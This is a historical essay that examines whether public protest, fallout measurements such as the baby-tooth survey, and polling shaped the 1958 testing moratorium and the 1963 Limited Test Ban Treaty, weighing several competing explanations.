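On 2 April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, asked the nuclear powers for a "standstill agreement" to stop their explosions while they negotiated disarmament. More than 100 Labour members of the British parliament signed a petition of their own. American officials briefly considered a halt, but after a study that June President Eisenhower reaffirmed his opposition to a test ban.

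The largest campaign was in Japan. In the spring of 1954, housewives in the Suginami district of Tokyo began collecting signatures for a ban on hydrogen bombs, which was a much bigger demand than an end to tests. Local groups around the country copied them, and by August 1955 they had more than 30 million signatures, equal to about a third of the population. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been bombed less than ten years before the petition began, so Japanese people had reasons to sign that nobody else had.

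Adlai Stevenson brought the cause into national politics in the United States. In April 1956 he told newspaper editors that the country should stop testing large hydrogen bombs, and he returned to the idea in his autumn campaign for president. Eisenhower replied that Stevenson wanted America to stop alone and that any ban needed strict verification. Graham argues that Stevenson made this reply easy, because he either called for a one-sided halt or failed to stress that the Soviet Union would have to stop as well. Pollsters at the National Opinion Research Center understood him more generously at the time, describing his proposal to voters as an offer to stop "assuming Russia and England will do the same".

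Eisenhower won 41 states, and most political reporters thought the testing issue had hurt Stevenson. It probably decided few votes. When pollsters asked people to name the most important issues in the election, 1 per cent in June and 5 per cent in October mentioned stopping the tests. In Minnesota, 17 per cent called it a major election issue when an interviewer suggested it. The campaign did divide the parties over testing for a while. Graham found that Republicans and Democrats differed sharply during the election and for about six months afterwards, but hardly at all before or later.

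### Scientists, advertisers and marchers

Linus Pauling wrote his petition in St. Louis in May 1957, with Barry Commoner's help. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a version with more than 9,000 names from over 40 countries, and the total later passed 11,000. The signers called for an international agreement to stop all tests immediately, as a first step towards disarmament.

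The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, became the most important of the American groups. Peace activists planned it in 1957 and recruited Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker, to lead it. SANE worked mainly through publicity and lobbying. It announced itself that November in a large *New York Times* advertisement that began, "We are facing a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed." The organisers had planned a short campaign, but so many readers wrote in that local committees formed, and SANE eventually had 150 chapters, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. In May 1960 it filled Madison Square Garden in New York for a rally whose speakers ranged from Alfred Landon, a former Republican candidate for president, to the socialist Norman Thomas. Five thousand people then marched with Thomas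 to the United Nations.

SANE's best-known advertisement, by the agency Doyle Dane Bernbach, appeared in April 1962, days before the United States resumed testing in the atmosphere. It showed Benjamin Spock, author of the country's most popular book on raising children, frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock is worried". Millions of parents already took his advice. Although the girl was healthy, the picture showed the public a person whom worldwide fallout might harm, as the Lucky Dragon had done for local fallout.

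At Easter 1958, several thousand British protesters set out on foot from Trafalgar Square in London for the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, about 50 miles away. A smaller number walked the whole distance over four days. The march became an annual event, and by the early 1960s tens of thousands of people joined its final stage. Most of them objected to the tests, but their main demand was for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did.

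Women Strike for Peace had no membership list and almost no central office. Dagmar Wilson, who illustrated children's books in Washington, and a few friends called for a one-day strike on 1 November 1961, and word spread through telephone calls, Christmas card lists and other women's groups. The strike took place two days after the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. The organisers estimated that 50,000 women in about 60 cities left their homes and jobs to march and lobby officials. They wanted an end to the arms race and to nuclear tests, and complained in particular about strontium-90 in their children's milk.

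### What the pollsters asked

Pollsters asked Americans about stopping nuclear tests in 1954 and again in 1957, but they changed the question. In 1954, 20 per cent said the United States should call off its tests. In 1957, 63 per cent said it should stop if every other country did. Writers on this period often report these figures as a rise in support for a test ban, but because the questions differed, the figures are not good evidence that measurement and protest moved public opinion.

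Graham compared 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of elites. The table gives some of the questions, slightly shortened.

| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Should the US call off the rest of the planned hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | Should the US continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or stop them now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| March 1955, asked only of the 80% | Would it be a good idea if all countries, including Russia and the US, signed an agreement to stop? | 62% good idea |
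| April 1957 | If all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop, should the US agree to stop? | 63% should agree |
| November 1959 | The US and Russia have agreed to stop until the end of the year. Should this continue next year? | 77% yes |
| March 1960, Minnesota only | Is it a good or a poor idea for the US to start testing again this year? | 51% poor, 28% good |
| September 1961, Minnesota only | The US began testing again soon after Russia did. Do you approve? | 89% approve |

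The two questions from March 1955 are the most useful, because the same people answered both. Sixty-two per cent of 80 per cent is about 50 per cent of the whole sample. Graham adds the 15 per cent who wanted America to stop in any case, on the reasonable assumption that they would also have welcomed a joint ban:

50% + 15% = 65% in favour of a joint ban

About as many Americans favoured a joint ban on testing in 1955 as in 1957. Yet in another poll in March 1955, only 17 per cent could correctly explain what fallout was. At that time SANE did not exist, Pauling had not written his petition, and Stevenson had not raised the issue.

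Eugene Rosi, a political scientist, noticed in 1964 that people answered differently when asked about stopping tests alone than when asked about both sides stopping. Graham credits him with the discovery but disagrees with his conclusion that opinion was volatile. Graham argues that throughout the decade most Americans wanted both sides to stop but did not want to stop alone.

The figure of 77 per cent for late 1959 comes from Rosi's 1965 study of opinion on tests and fallout, as cited by Boyer. It is higher than the support Graham found for almost any other limit on testing, which is awkward for his claim that the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had little public support and that Eisenhower went against the majority in agreeing to it. The wording of the poll question probably explains the high figure. Gallup described the moratorium as an agreement with Russia, which made it sound like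 the joint ban that people had favoured all along.

### Did measurement cause the protest?

Measurements of fallout in baby teeth could not have started the protest movement, which was already seven years old when the results came out. The Public Health Service published its milk results earlier, in 1958, but that was still after the Japanese petition, Stevenson's campaign, the first version of Pauling's petition and the founding of SANE. Concern about the arms race had led to proposals to stop testing even before the fallout scare. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, suggested a test ban to President Truman in 1952, and Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a moratorium to Eisenhower in February 1954, just before Bravo.

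Protest also prompted some of the research on fallout. After the Bravo test, Eisenhower's administration at first resisted outside studies of fallout. In 1955 it accepted two, by the National Academy of Sciences and the United Nations, and Graham attributes the change to public pressure. The founders of the St. Louis tooth survey were also worried about fallout before they collected any teeth.

Measurements helped keep the campaign going once it had started. In 1959 there were reports of strontium-90 in wheat and milk, and the *Saturday Evening Post* ran a two-part article called "Fallout: The Silent Killer". The share of Americans who could explain what fallout was rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in 1961, the largest rise in knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear issue. In April 1957, 52 per cent thought fallout from the current tests was a real danger. That month, 60 per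 cent told University of Michigan researchers that they were very interested in reading about the effects of atomic bombs on human beings, almost as many as wanted to read about the causes of economic depressions.

People who worried about fallout did not necessarily want the tests stopped. In November 1961, after two months of huge Soviet explosions, 61 per cent of Americans still did not think there was enough fallout in the air to endanger people. In polls from 1958 to 1963, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting the tests stopped or for supporting a ban. Support for testing was strongest in the Rocky Mountain states, the region closest to the Nevada test site, and weakest on the Pacific Coast.

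A Minnesota poll of May 1958 helps explain why the movement could look so different from the public. Sixty-two per cent of Minnesotans wanted that year's Pacific tests to go ahead, and 24 per cent wanted them cancelled. Among those who wanted them cancelled, 44 per cent mentioned fallout, far more than gave any other reason. Anyone who spent time with opponents of testing would have heard a great deal about fallout, but only about a tenth of Minnesotans both wanted the tests cancelled and mentioned fallout as a reason.

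Fallout may still have been important. A tenth of the American public was many millions of people, and few movements have had that many committed supporters. The polls also measured which answer people chose much better than how strongly they felt, so they could have missed a real effect. Boyer thinks the organised campaign "unquestionably intensified public opposition". It may well have made people feel more strongly, even though the size of the majority for a joint ban barely changed.

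### The fear of war

War frightened more people than fallout did. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, according to Boyer. In four Gallup polls that year, between 1 and 3 per cent named nuclear testing as the most important problem. Both figures depend on how pollsters sorted the answers, and some people who said "war" may also have been thinking of tests, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

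The government had done a lot to spread this fear through its civil defence programme, which gave Americans air-raid drills at school, warning sirens and films about surviving an attack. But officials were unhappy when others frightened the public. In December 1959 the head of civil defence complained to the cabinet that *On the Beach*, a film in which fallout from a nuclear war kills everyone on Earth, left audiences feeling hopeless.

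Films like that linked the two fears, and so did the campaigners. SANE held its Madison Square Garden rally when neither superpower had tested a bomb for 18 months, and its speakers called for an end to the nuclear arms race. If fresh fallout had been the main thing driving the movement, it should have been shrinking by then. Many protesters probably saw strontium-90 in milk as both a danger in itself and a sign of what a war would do.

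### Why support fell when tension rose

Fear of war gave people a reason to stop the tests but also a reason to want better bombs than the other side had, so it did not reliably help the protesters. Boyer writes that opposition to testing rose when relations with Moscow improved and fell when they got worse. The largest swing, in 1961, was towards testing. It began before the Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would test again, although people usually date it to that announcement. Minnesotans opposed new American tests by 51 to 28 per cent in March 1960, but by January 1961 a majority favoured testing, and national and state polls that June and July showed the same.

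Part of this may be due to how the questions were worded. The 1961 questions reminded people that the United States had stopped testing in the hope of a treaty and that nobody had signed one. The 1960 question did not mention a treaty. But the U-2 affair and the failed Paris summit also came between the two polls, and a ban looked much less likely after them.

Opinion shifted once the Soviet tests began, and 89 per cent of Minnesotans approved of the American decision to follow. Those first American tests were underground, and people were slower to accept new ones in the atmosphere. When Gallup told respondents in November 1961 that the Soviet tests were above ground and the American ones below it, slightly more opposed American atmospheric tests than supported them. An Iowa poll that month, which did not make the comparison, found 55 per cent in favour. By March 1962 more than 60 per cent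 of Americans supported atmospheric tests, although fallout was no less dangerous than before.

Graham argues that people had not really changed their minds. Someone who wants both sides to stop, but does not want to stop alone, will support a moratorium while it lasts and support testing as soon as the other side breaks it. Distrust of the Soviet Union made this shift more likely. In April 1957, 87 per cent of Minnesotans thought that America could not count on Russia to halt its tests if both sides agreed to stop. Graham's argument explains September 1961 very well, but it works less well for the preceding months, when the Soviet Union was still keeping its promise, unless people had already given up on a treaty.

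In September 1961 Gallup found that people in Britain and New Delhi were more likely than the Americans it polled to blame the United States for the new Soviet tests. Five per cent of respondents in three large American cities thought American actions were considerably to blame, compared with 16 per cent in Britain and 26 per cent in New Delhi.

The two American appeals that did most to connect fallout with children, Women Strike for Peace and the Spock advertisement, both came while public support for more tests was growing.

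### How officials answered

Officials at first disputed the injuries of the Lucky Dragon's crew. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that the men's burns probably came from chemicals in the coral dust, not radioactivity. In private he told Eisenhower's press secretary that the boat was a "Red spy outfit". The administration also tried some openness, releasing photographs of the first hydrogen bomb test and showing a half-hour film of it on evening television. In February 1955 the commission published a report on fallout that named strontium-90 and iodine-131 as the main hazards but assured Americans that the tests posed little danger. The report came out just as a new test series was starting in Nevada, and it intensified the dispute.

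Later the officials and their allies relied on comparisons. Time's *The H-Bomb Argument* answered Stevenson in 1956 with the National Academy of Sciences' estimate that 30 more years of tests at the recent rate would give the average person about a thirtieth of the radiation they would get from routine X-rays. It also quoted Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, as saying that even endless testing might raise strontium-90 in people to only 6.4 per cent of the permissible limit. These serious figures were a fair reply to anyone who expected to be poisoned, but a weaker one to a parent, since a patient can refuse an X-ray and usually benefits from it.

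Edward Teller made the broader case when he debated Pauling on a San Francisco television station in February 1958. He repeated his usual point that nobody had proved any harm, and said that any harm would be trivial compared with a nuclear war, which the tests helped to prevent. The philosopher Sidney Hook, who took Teller's side in the wider dispute, conceded more, calling the effects of fallout "part of the tragic costs of freedom". Arms Control Wonk judges that this argument won the debate. If so, its success was brief, because the moratorium began that autumn.

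Some officials questioned the protesters' loyalty. When the scientists' petition appeared in June 1957, Eisenhower said it looked almost like "an organized affair". The FBI watched Pauling closely, and the State Department refused him a passport for a time. Arms Control Wonk attributes both to his campaign against the tests, but the passport refusals took place between 1952 and 1954, so they stemmed from his earlier politics. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered him to name the people who had helped collect signatures. He refused, and the senators eventually dropped the matter.

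The same subcommittee did more damage to SANE. Its acting chairman, Thomas Dodd, was a Democrat who supported testing. Shortly before the Madison Square Garden rally, he questioned its organiser, Henry Abrams, about communist connections. Abrams would not answer, and Cousins dismissed him. SANE then announced that communists were not welcome as members, and many of its New York supporters left in disgust.

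When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned leaders of Women Strike for Peace in December 1962, hundreds of other women asked to testify too. Women filled the hearing room, brought their babies, and gave each witness flowers. Asked whether she would let communists join, Dagmar Wilson, one of the group's leaders, said she could not stop them and would not want to. The hearing failed to intimidate the women, and newspapers made fun of the committee.

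## Whether public pressure produced the treaty

For four years the United States offered the Soviet Union something close to the treaty they eventually signed. Eisenhower proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one in September 1961, and in August 1962 they offered one that also covered space and water. Khrushchev refused each time. The Soviet Union made its own offer in November 1961, but it included an unverified halt to underground tests, which the United States and Britain would not accept. On 2 July 1963, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev called for a ban that did not cover underground tests. A good explanation of the treaty has to cover why the United States was willing for so long and why the Soviet Union changed its mind in 1963.

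### Four explanations

Lawrence Wittner, a historian and author of three volumes on the disarmament movement, makes the fullest case for public pressure. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, a report of a talk he gave, describes his view that public opinion was "the critical factor" whenever governments limited or gave up nuclear weapons. He credits it with both the 1958 moratorium and the treaty. Two commentators on the talk agreed with much of this but gave the movement less credit. David Patterson, a former editor of the State Department's published records, called it one of several important influences on mostly pragmatic leaders. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, said that he and his colleagues had responded to the movement every day, but that officials also worked hard to win the public over to their own plans.

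Other explanations start from the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's wish to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, or Khrushchev's troubles with China and West Germany. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | When a treaty should come | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | When opposition to testing is strongest | An end to fallout, whatever happens underground |
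| The missile crisis | Soon after October 1962 | Something that makes war less likely |
| Kennedy's wish to stop new nuclear powers | Before China's first test | A ban on underground tests too, with as many countries as possible |
| Khrushchev's worries about China and West Germany | When the quarrel with Beijing comes into the open | Terms that West Germany will sign and China will refuse |

None of these explanations fits completely. American opposition to testing was weak in 1961 and 1962, and no poll suggests that a new wave of protest forced any leader to act in July 1963. The timing of the missile crisis roughly fits, but talks failed in January 1963 and prospects looked poor that spring. A treaty that allowed underground tests was only a partial barrier to new nuclear powers. Khrushchev's quarrel with China fits the date best, but it does not explain why he thought a test ban would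 hurt Beijing.

The treaty's contents do little to show whether public pressure produced it, because the tests that spread fallout were also the tests that each side could detect without sending inspectors. Governments that wanted to calm the public would have banned those tests and allowed the rest, but so would governments that did not care about fallout and could not agree on inspections.

### What American officials told each other

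In May 1954, about two months after the Bravo test, Eisenhower told the National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He thought that accepting a moratorium might put the Russians in an awkward position. The remark, from records that Burr and Montford collected, is good evidence that America's reputation bothered him but weak evidence that it changed his policy, since he reaffirmed his opposition to a ban the next month and went on testing for four years.

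By 1958 Eisenhower had other reasons to stop testing. In March a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that the United States should be ahead in nearly every size of weapon by the end of the year, so a halt would preserve an American lead. The panel also thought that a mixture of instruments, inspections and overflights could catch most cheating. Days later the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. In April the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and warned that Japan, West Germany and Britain might drift away. In August Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, who hated the idea of a moratorium, that the Atomic Energy Commission's position offered only an endless arms race.

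Public opinion, technical advantage and Eisenhower's own dislike of the arms race all favored a moratorium that summer, and the records don't show which of them were necessary. But Dulles could hardly have worried about isolation if few people abroad had minded the tests. Wittner's case looks stronger for the moratorium than for any other decision in this history.

A few months later, public opinion worked against the kind of treaty the fallout protests are supposed to have won. In January 1959 John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the commission, suggested that the United States propose a ban on atmospheric tests only. He wanted to keep testing, and such a ban would still allow underground tests. Dulles turned him down because of "public relations": the world expected a comprehensive ban, and if Washington backed away from it, the Russians could break off the talks and blame the Americans.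 Eisenhower adopted something close to McCone's idea in April, when the talks were stuck on whether Moscow could veto inspections.

Officials worried mostly about opinion outside the United States. In 1961 Kennedy expected a bad reaction around the world if he resumed testing. The State Department sent its embassy in Tokyo material to convince the Japanese government that America was negotiating in good faith, and Kennedy asked his ambassador in India to win over Nehru. India later obtained a United Nations resolution for a ban without the inspections Washington wanted. Macmillan, who faced the Aldermaston marchers at home, pressed both Eisenhower and Kennedy for an agreement. American voters come up much less often in the surviving records, perhaps partly because diplomatic files record foreign opinion and presidents seldom dictate memos about losing votes over fallout.

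Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, a motive that owed little to protest. At a news conference in March 1963 he said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard". China worried him most, and his advisers discussed attacking its nuclear programme, possibly together with the Soviet Union. In July 1962 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, had told Kennedy that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States because it was ahead, and that an atmospheric ban would let it test underground without worrying that the Soviets were cheating.

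Fear of a Chinese bomb explains why Kennedy kept seeking a test ban better than it explains the limited treaty he got. His arms control agency concluded in February 1963 that a test ban by itself would do little to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons, though it might make other measures easier. A ban on atmospheric tests alone would do even less, because those countries could test underground. According to Burr and Montford, some of Kennedy's advisers had doubts for this reason, but "believed it was worth a try". China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

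### Why Khrushchev said yes

Khrushchev also wanted to keep certain countries from getting nuclear weapons, above all West Germany. The United States was proposing a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Washington saw the fleet as a way to keep the Germans from wanting their own bomb, but Moscow saw it as a way of giving them one. As early as March 1958, State Department analysts guessed that the Soviets considered a test ban "a relatively cheap way" of preventing a fourth country from becoming a nuclear power, and that it would also help them resist Chinese requests for weapons.

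By July 1963 the Soviet and Chinese parties were quarrelling openly. Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy at about the same time as Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham were there negotiating the treaty for the United States and Britain. The wife of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the American ambassador at a party that the treaty would help call Beijing to account when it tested. On 30 July the CIA gave the Joint Chiefs a list of Soviet motives that included China, the spread of nuclear weapons, and better relations in Europe that would let Khrushchev cut military spending. Kennedy had hoped for more than shared disapproval of China and told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion.

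The explanation that Khrushchev signed the treaty to isolate China depends on public pressure, though it is usually presented as an alternative to it. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to show that the Chinese were the only ones refusing to cooperate on "this highly emotional subject". Refusing to sign a treaty embarrasses a country only if other people care about the treaty. By 1963, people in Asia and Africa, whose support Moscow and Beijing were competing for, cared a good deal about nuclear tests. The protests and fallout reports of the previous nine years had made testing an issue that one communist government could use against another.

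Khrushchev himself also told Harriman and Hailsham that a ban on tests in the three environments would satisfy world opinion. He opposed a clause allowing explosions for peaceful purposes because he thought the world would not understand it. The Atomic Energy Commission badly wanted the clause (its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had been talking about blasting a new Panama Canal), but the negotiators quickly dropped it. Not everything Khrushchev told two Western diplomats should be taken at face value, but in this case the treaty's text reflects concern for opinion.

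The missile crisis probably made both leaders want an agreement, but it did not immediately change either one's position on the terms. When the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, discussed a test ban with Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, at the end of November 1962, they disagreed about inspection much as their governments had before. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year that winter, and the Americans wanted at least several more. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add any. Fear of war can explain why the two governments kept talking, but if it had been their only reason, they could have signed many other agreements instead.

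### Pressure inside the Soviet Union

Soviet citizens could not march against Soviet tests. The scientists who built the bombs were best placed to object, and a few did. In the spring of 1954 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme, and several colleagues drafted an article warning that a war with hydrogen bombs could end life on Earth. The leadership did not publish it. Andrei Sakharov, who had done much of the work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that in 1958 he persuaded Kurchatov to fly to Crimea and ask Khrushchev, who was on holiday there, not to resume testing. Khrushchev refused, and Soviet tests began again that autumn, shortly before the moratorium.

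In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note at a meeting arguing against another round of tests. Khrushchev responded in front of the other guests with an angry speech about scientists meddling in politics. Sakharov thought he had some influence later, in 1962, when he suggested to the minister in charge of the weapons programme that Moscow revive the idea of a ban that exempted underground tests, and heard that people higher up were interested. He may have had some influence, but Washington and London were already suggesting the same thing.

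More than 200 members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed Linus Pauling's petition. They were agreeing with their government, which had been calling for a test ban since the mid-1950s. American signers were opposing their government's policy, and some of them suffered for it. Moscow's change of policy in 1961 was a better test of whether Soviet scientists would dissent, and no comparable Soviet petition followed.

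Opinion abroad mattered to Moscow, though the Soviet leaders mostly tried to use it. They halted nuclear testing in March 1958, which put Washington in an awkward position, as they surely intended. In August 1961 they gave up that advantage by announcing that they would resume testing. They had carried out far fewer tests than the Americans, Khrushchev's military wanted new weapons, and the crisis over Berlin gave him a reason to look frightening. That October the UN General Assembly asked him not to explode the 50-megaton bomb, but he went ahead. Even nearly universal disapproval did not stop the Soviet leadership when it believed it was behind.

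### The baby teeth, a telephone call and a hearing

Kennedy did not need the St. Louis tooth survey to persuade him to accept a test ban. The most popular story about the treaty, found in The Appendix, is that the survey "ultimately persuaded" him to sign. But he and Macmillan publicly offered an atmospheric ban on 3 September 1961, more than two months before the first tooth results appeared in *Science*. Five months after they appeared, he resumed atmospheric tests. Khrushchev was the one refusing to sign, and nobody claims that the survey changed his mind.

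The results may well have reached Kennedy. Alvarez and Mangano say that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, received the survey's findings and discussed them with him. They also quote an adviser who recalled telling Kennedy that rain brings fallout to earth. Kennedy looked out of the window, asked whether it was in the rain out there, then said nothing for several minutes. They credit the story to a biography by Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, though other versions identify the adviser as Wiesner. The story plausibly shows that fallout troubled Kennedy, but it doesn't mention teeth, and Alvarez and Mangano don't date it.

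In some versions of the story, Kennedy telephones Louise Reiss, the survey's first director, to talk about the results. The Modern Rogue's *How Louise Reiss Saved The World With Radioactive Baby Teeth* includes the call but doesn't date it. The *New York Times* obituary, *Dr. Louise Reiss, Who Helped Ban Atomic Testing, Dies at 90* (Hevesi, 2011), does not mention a call, though Reiss's son was one of its sources. The call may still have happened, but if it was about published results, Kennedy made it after he had offered the ban.

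The other piece of evidence is the testimony to Congress of her husband, Eric Reiss. Hevesi says he presented the tooth findings to a Senate committee in June 1963, two months before the treaty was signed. Alvarez and Mangano say he did so in August. Reiss and seven others wrote a statement that survives from 21 August, 16 days after the three governments signed the treaty and 34 days before the Senate voted on it. The statement went to a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses of Congress.

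Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues (1963) told the subcommittee about a different kind of fallout, iodine-131 in fresh milk near the Nevada test site. The Atomic Energy Commission had called the area safe based on measurements of radiation that reached people from outside the body. The St. Louis group pointed out that cows graze over a large area and that a child's thyroid concentrates the iodine in their milk. A child who drank milk from a pasture at the commission's maximum safe reading could therefore receive 175 to 1,200 rads to the thyroid (a rad is a unit of the energy that radiation leaves in tissue). The group estimated that about one in 285 children who received 100 rads might develop thyroid cancer. Officials could have prevented most of this exposure by telling families to buy milk from somewhere else.

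*Local Fallout*, the published version, summarises the group's recommendations as better monitoring and medical checks for people who had been exposed. It also reports that at least seven underground tests had leaked enough to contaminate places nearby, which was an awkward finding for the treaty. Reiss may have mentioned the teeth when he spoke, but the document seems unlikely to have persuaded the Senate to support a ban.

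Reiss may also have appeared before Congress in June. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Fallout, Radiation Standards, and Countermeasures* (1963) records hearings that the same subcommittee held on 3, 4 and 6 June, so the obituary may be describing a second appearance. In that case, Reiss would have appeared a few days before Kennedy's speech at American University, but 21 months after Kennedy offered an atmospheric ban.

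The survey could still have mattered more slowly, by giving parents a reason to dislike the tests and by making an atmospheric ban easier to defend once it existed. Louise Reiss seems to have seen it that way, writing to a colleague in 1996 that organised people can put pressure on a government "if they come up with data instead of rhetoric".

### The pickets at the White House

In the autumn of 1961, Wittner, then a student at Columbia, took a bus to Washington and picketed the White House with a sign that read "Kennedy, Don't Mimic the Russians!" He writes in an article for ZNetwork that he thought of the trip as an amusing anecdote until the 1990s, when he came across an interview with Adrian Fisher, who had been deputy director of Kennedy's arms control agency. Fisher said that Kennedy wanted to resume atmospheric tests but knew that many people would take offence. He mentioned the pickets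 outside and concluded, "And that's the reason we didn't resume atmospheric testing."

The United States did resume above-ground testing, on 25 April 1962, so the remark only makes sense as an explanation of the delay, which is how Wittner reads it. Kennedy had resumed underground testing in September 1961 and waited about seven months longer to test above ground.

The records support some of this. In October 1961 Seaborg advised Kennedy to approve the tests while the Soviets were still testing, because the reaction would be worse later. Kennedy allowed preparations but put off the decision. When he approved the series, he worried that someone would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada and wanted that test to come last, which suggests he thought the public minded. Seaborg's plan put most of the explosions in the Pacific and limited their total fission yield to reduce fallout.

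But the pickets were one of several reasons for the delay, and probably not the biggest. Kennedy had decided in July 1961, before the Soviets broke the moratorium, to prepare for tests "not earlier than 1962". In December he and Macmillan were still discussing whether the tests were necessary, and their experts told them that unless the West tested in the atmosphere, the Soviets might gain an overall advantage in two or three years. In early April the two leaders made a last attempt to get Khrushchev to accept international verification. Most Americans wanted the tests by then. Protest, at home and especially abroad, plausibly helped delay the tests by a few months and make the series a little cleaner, but it did not stop any planned series.

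### Norman Cousins as go-between

Norman Cousins of SANE is the best example of a protester who affected the treaty directly. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, describes how Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations between Moscow and the Vatican. Cousins visited Kennedy in November 1962, before the trip, and offered to carry a message. Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the president wanted peace and that a test ban was a good way towards it.

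Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev that December. Five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a letter accepting some inspections under a test ban. The two governments then disagreed over how many. Khrushchev believed the Americans had promised to settle for a low number. He had won over his colleagues on that basis, and he felt cheated when Washington asked for more. Rusk and Kennedy turned to Cousins again. Cousins talked with Khrushchev for six hours at Khrushchev's country house in April 1963. At the end, Khrushchev agreed to treat the dispute as "an honest misunderstanding" and said the next move was Kennedy's.

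Cousins urged Kennedy to make that move in public. On 30 April he proposed a speech offering the Russians a completely new start and supplied a draft. Sorensen used parts of it for the speech Kennedy gave at American University on 10 June. Arthur Schlesinger, another of Kennedy's aides, later wrote that the State Department would never have suggested such a speech on its own. Khrushchev called it the best by an American president since Roosevelt, and three weeks later dropped his objection to a limited ban.

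This is an impressive record for a magazine editor, but a strange example of public pressure, because Kennedy already wanted a treaty. He needed someone Khrushchev might believe, so he sent Cousins. Wittner concedes that Cousins had unusual access to the press and to powerful people, but argues that his place in the movement increased that access. This is probably true of his access to Khrushchev, who had reason to trust a man who had spent years criticising American tests.

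Cousins was also not the only channel. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev were writing to each other secretly that spring, and they agreed in those letters to hold talks in Moscow. Cousins's two visits were mostly attempts to rescue a comprehensive ban with inspections, and they failed to do so. He probably made a difference through the speech. Without it Khrushchev might have waited longer, and the delay could have mattered because Kennedy was killed that November.

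### Winning the Senate

Kennedy gave four reasons for the agreement when he presented it on television on 26 July 1963: it might reduce tension with Moscow, free the world from fallout, help stop the spread of nuclear weapons and slow the arms race. People remember the passage on fallout. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* quotes his words about "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". He granted that their number might look small compared with natural health risks, but said this was "not a statistical issue". Pauling had been making more or less the same argument for years.

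The treaty needed two-thirds of the senators voting, and Kennedy was not sure he had them. He asked Cousins to organise a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which ran advertisements and lobbied, while Cousins debated Edward Teller on television. So during ratification the government had already made its decision and was helping to raise a public campaign for it, much as Riveles described officials doing in later disputes. Most accounts describe pressure running the other way, from the public to the government.

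Looking back in the 1990s, Barry Commoner of the St. Louis committee recalled that letters from well-informed parents had won over the Senate, which he called a "nest of cold-warriors." He said the senators were impressed that people could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. But the letters at the start of the campaign seem to have been less encouraging. Cousins recalled hearing at the White House in early August that mail to Congress was running about 15 to 1 against the treaty. The American University speech had also drawn few letters. The White House counted fewer than 900, at a time when more than 28,000 people wrote about a bill on railway freight rates.

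The polls were a better measure of public opinion than the letters, and they were much more favourable. A Harris survey in September found about 80 per cent in favour of the treaty. This was consistent with earlier polls, which showed that most Americans had wanted a joint ban since at least 1955. The campaign probably had more effect on how safe senators felt voting for the treaty than on public opinion.

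The senators talked mainly about military strength. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opened the debate. Some of his colleagues feared that the treaty would make Americans complacent, and Kennedy wrote to the two party leaders to reassure them. In *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, an extract from the debate, Fulbright promises that the treaty would not ban the bomb or limit the use of nuclear weapons in a war. The Joint Chiefs had by then accepted the treaty, on conditions.

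The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds majority it needed. That margin makes it hard to believe that any one influence decided the result, whether letters from parents, the Citizens Committee or the Joint Chiefs' consent. But Kennedy had been worried enough in August to build a campaign, and senators might have behaved differently if they had expected trouble from their voters.

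### A treaty, a date and a kind of ban

If nobody had protested and people abroad had not cared about fallout, Kennedy would still have feared a Chinese bomb, and Khrushchev would still have been quarrelling with Beijing. Their disagreement about inspections would still have prevented a comprehensive ban. They could have agreed to ban atmospheric tests, but it is not clear why they would have. An atmospheric ban did little to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons, and it could embarrass China only if other countries disapproved of testing.

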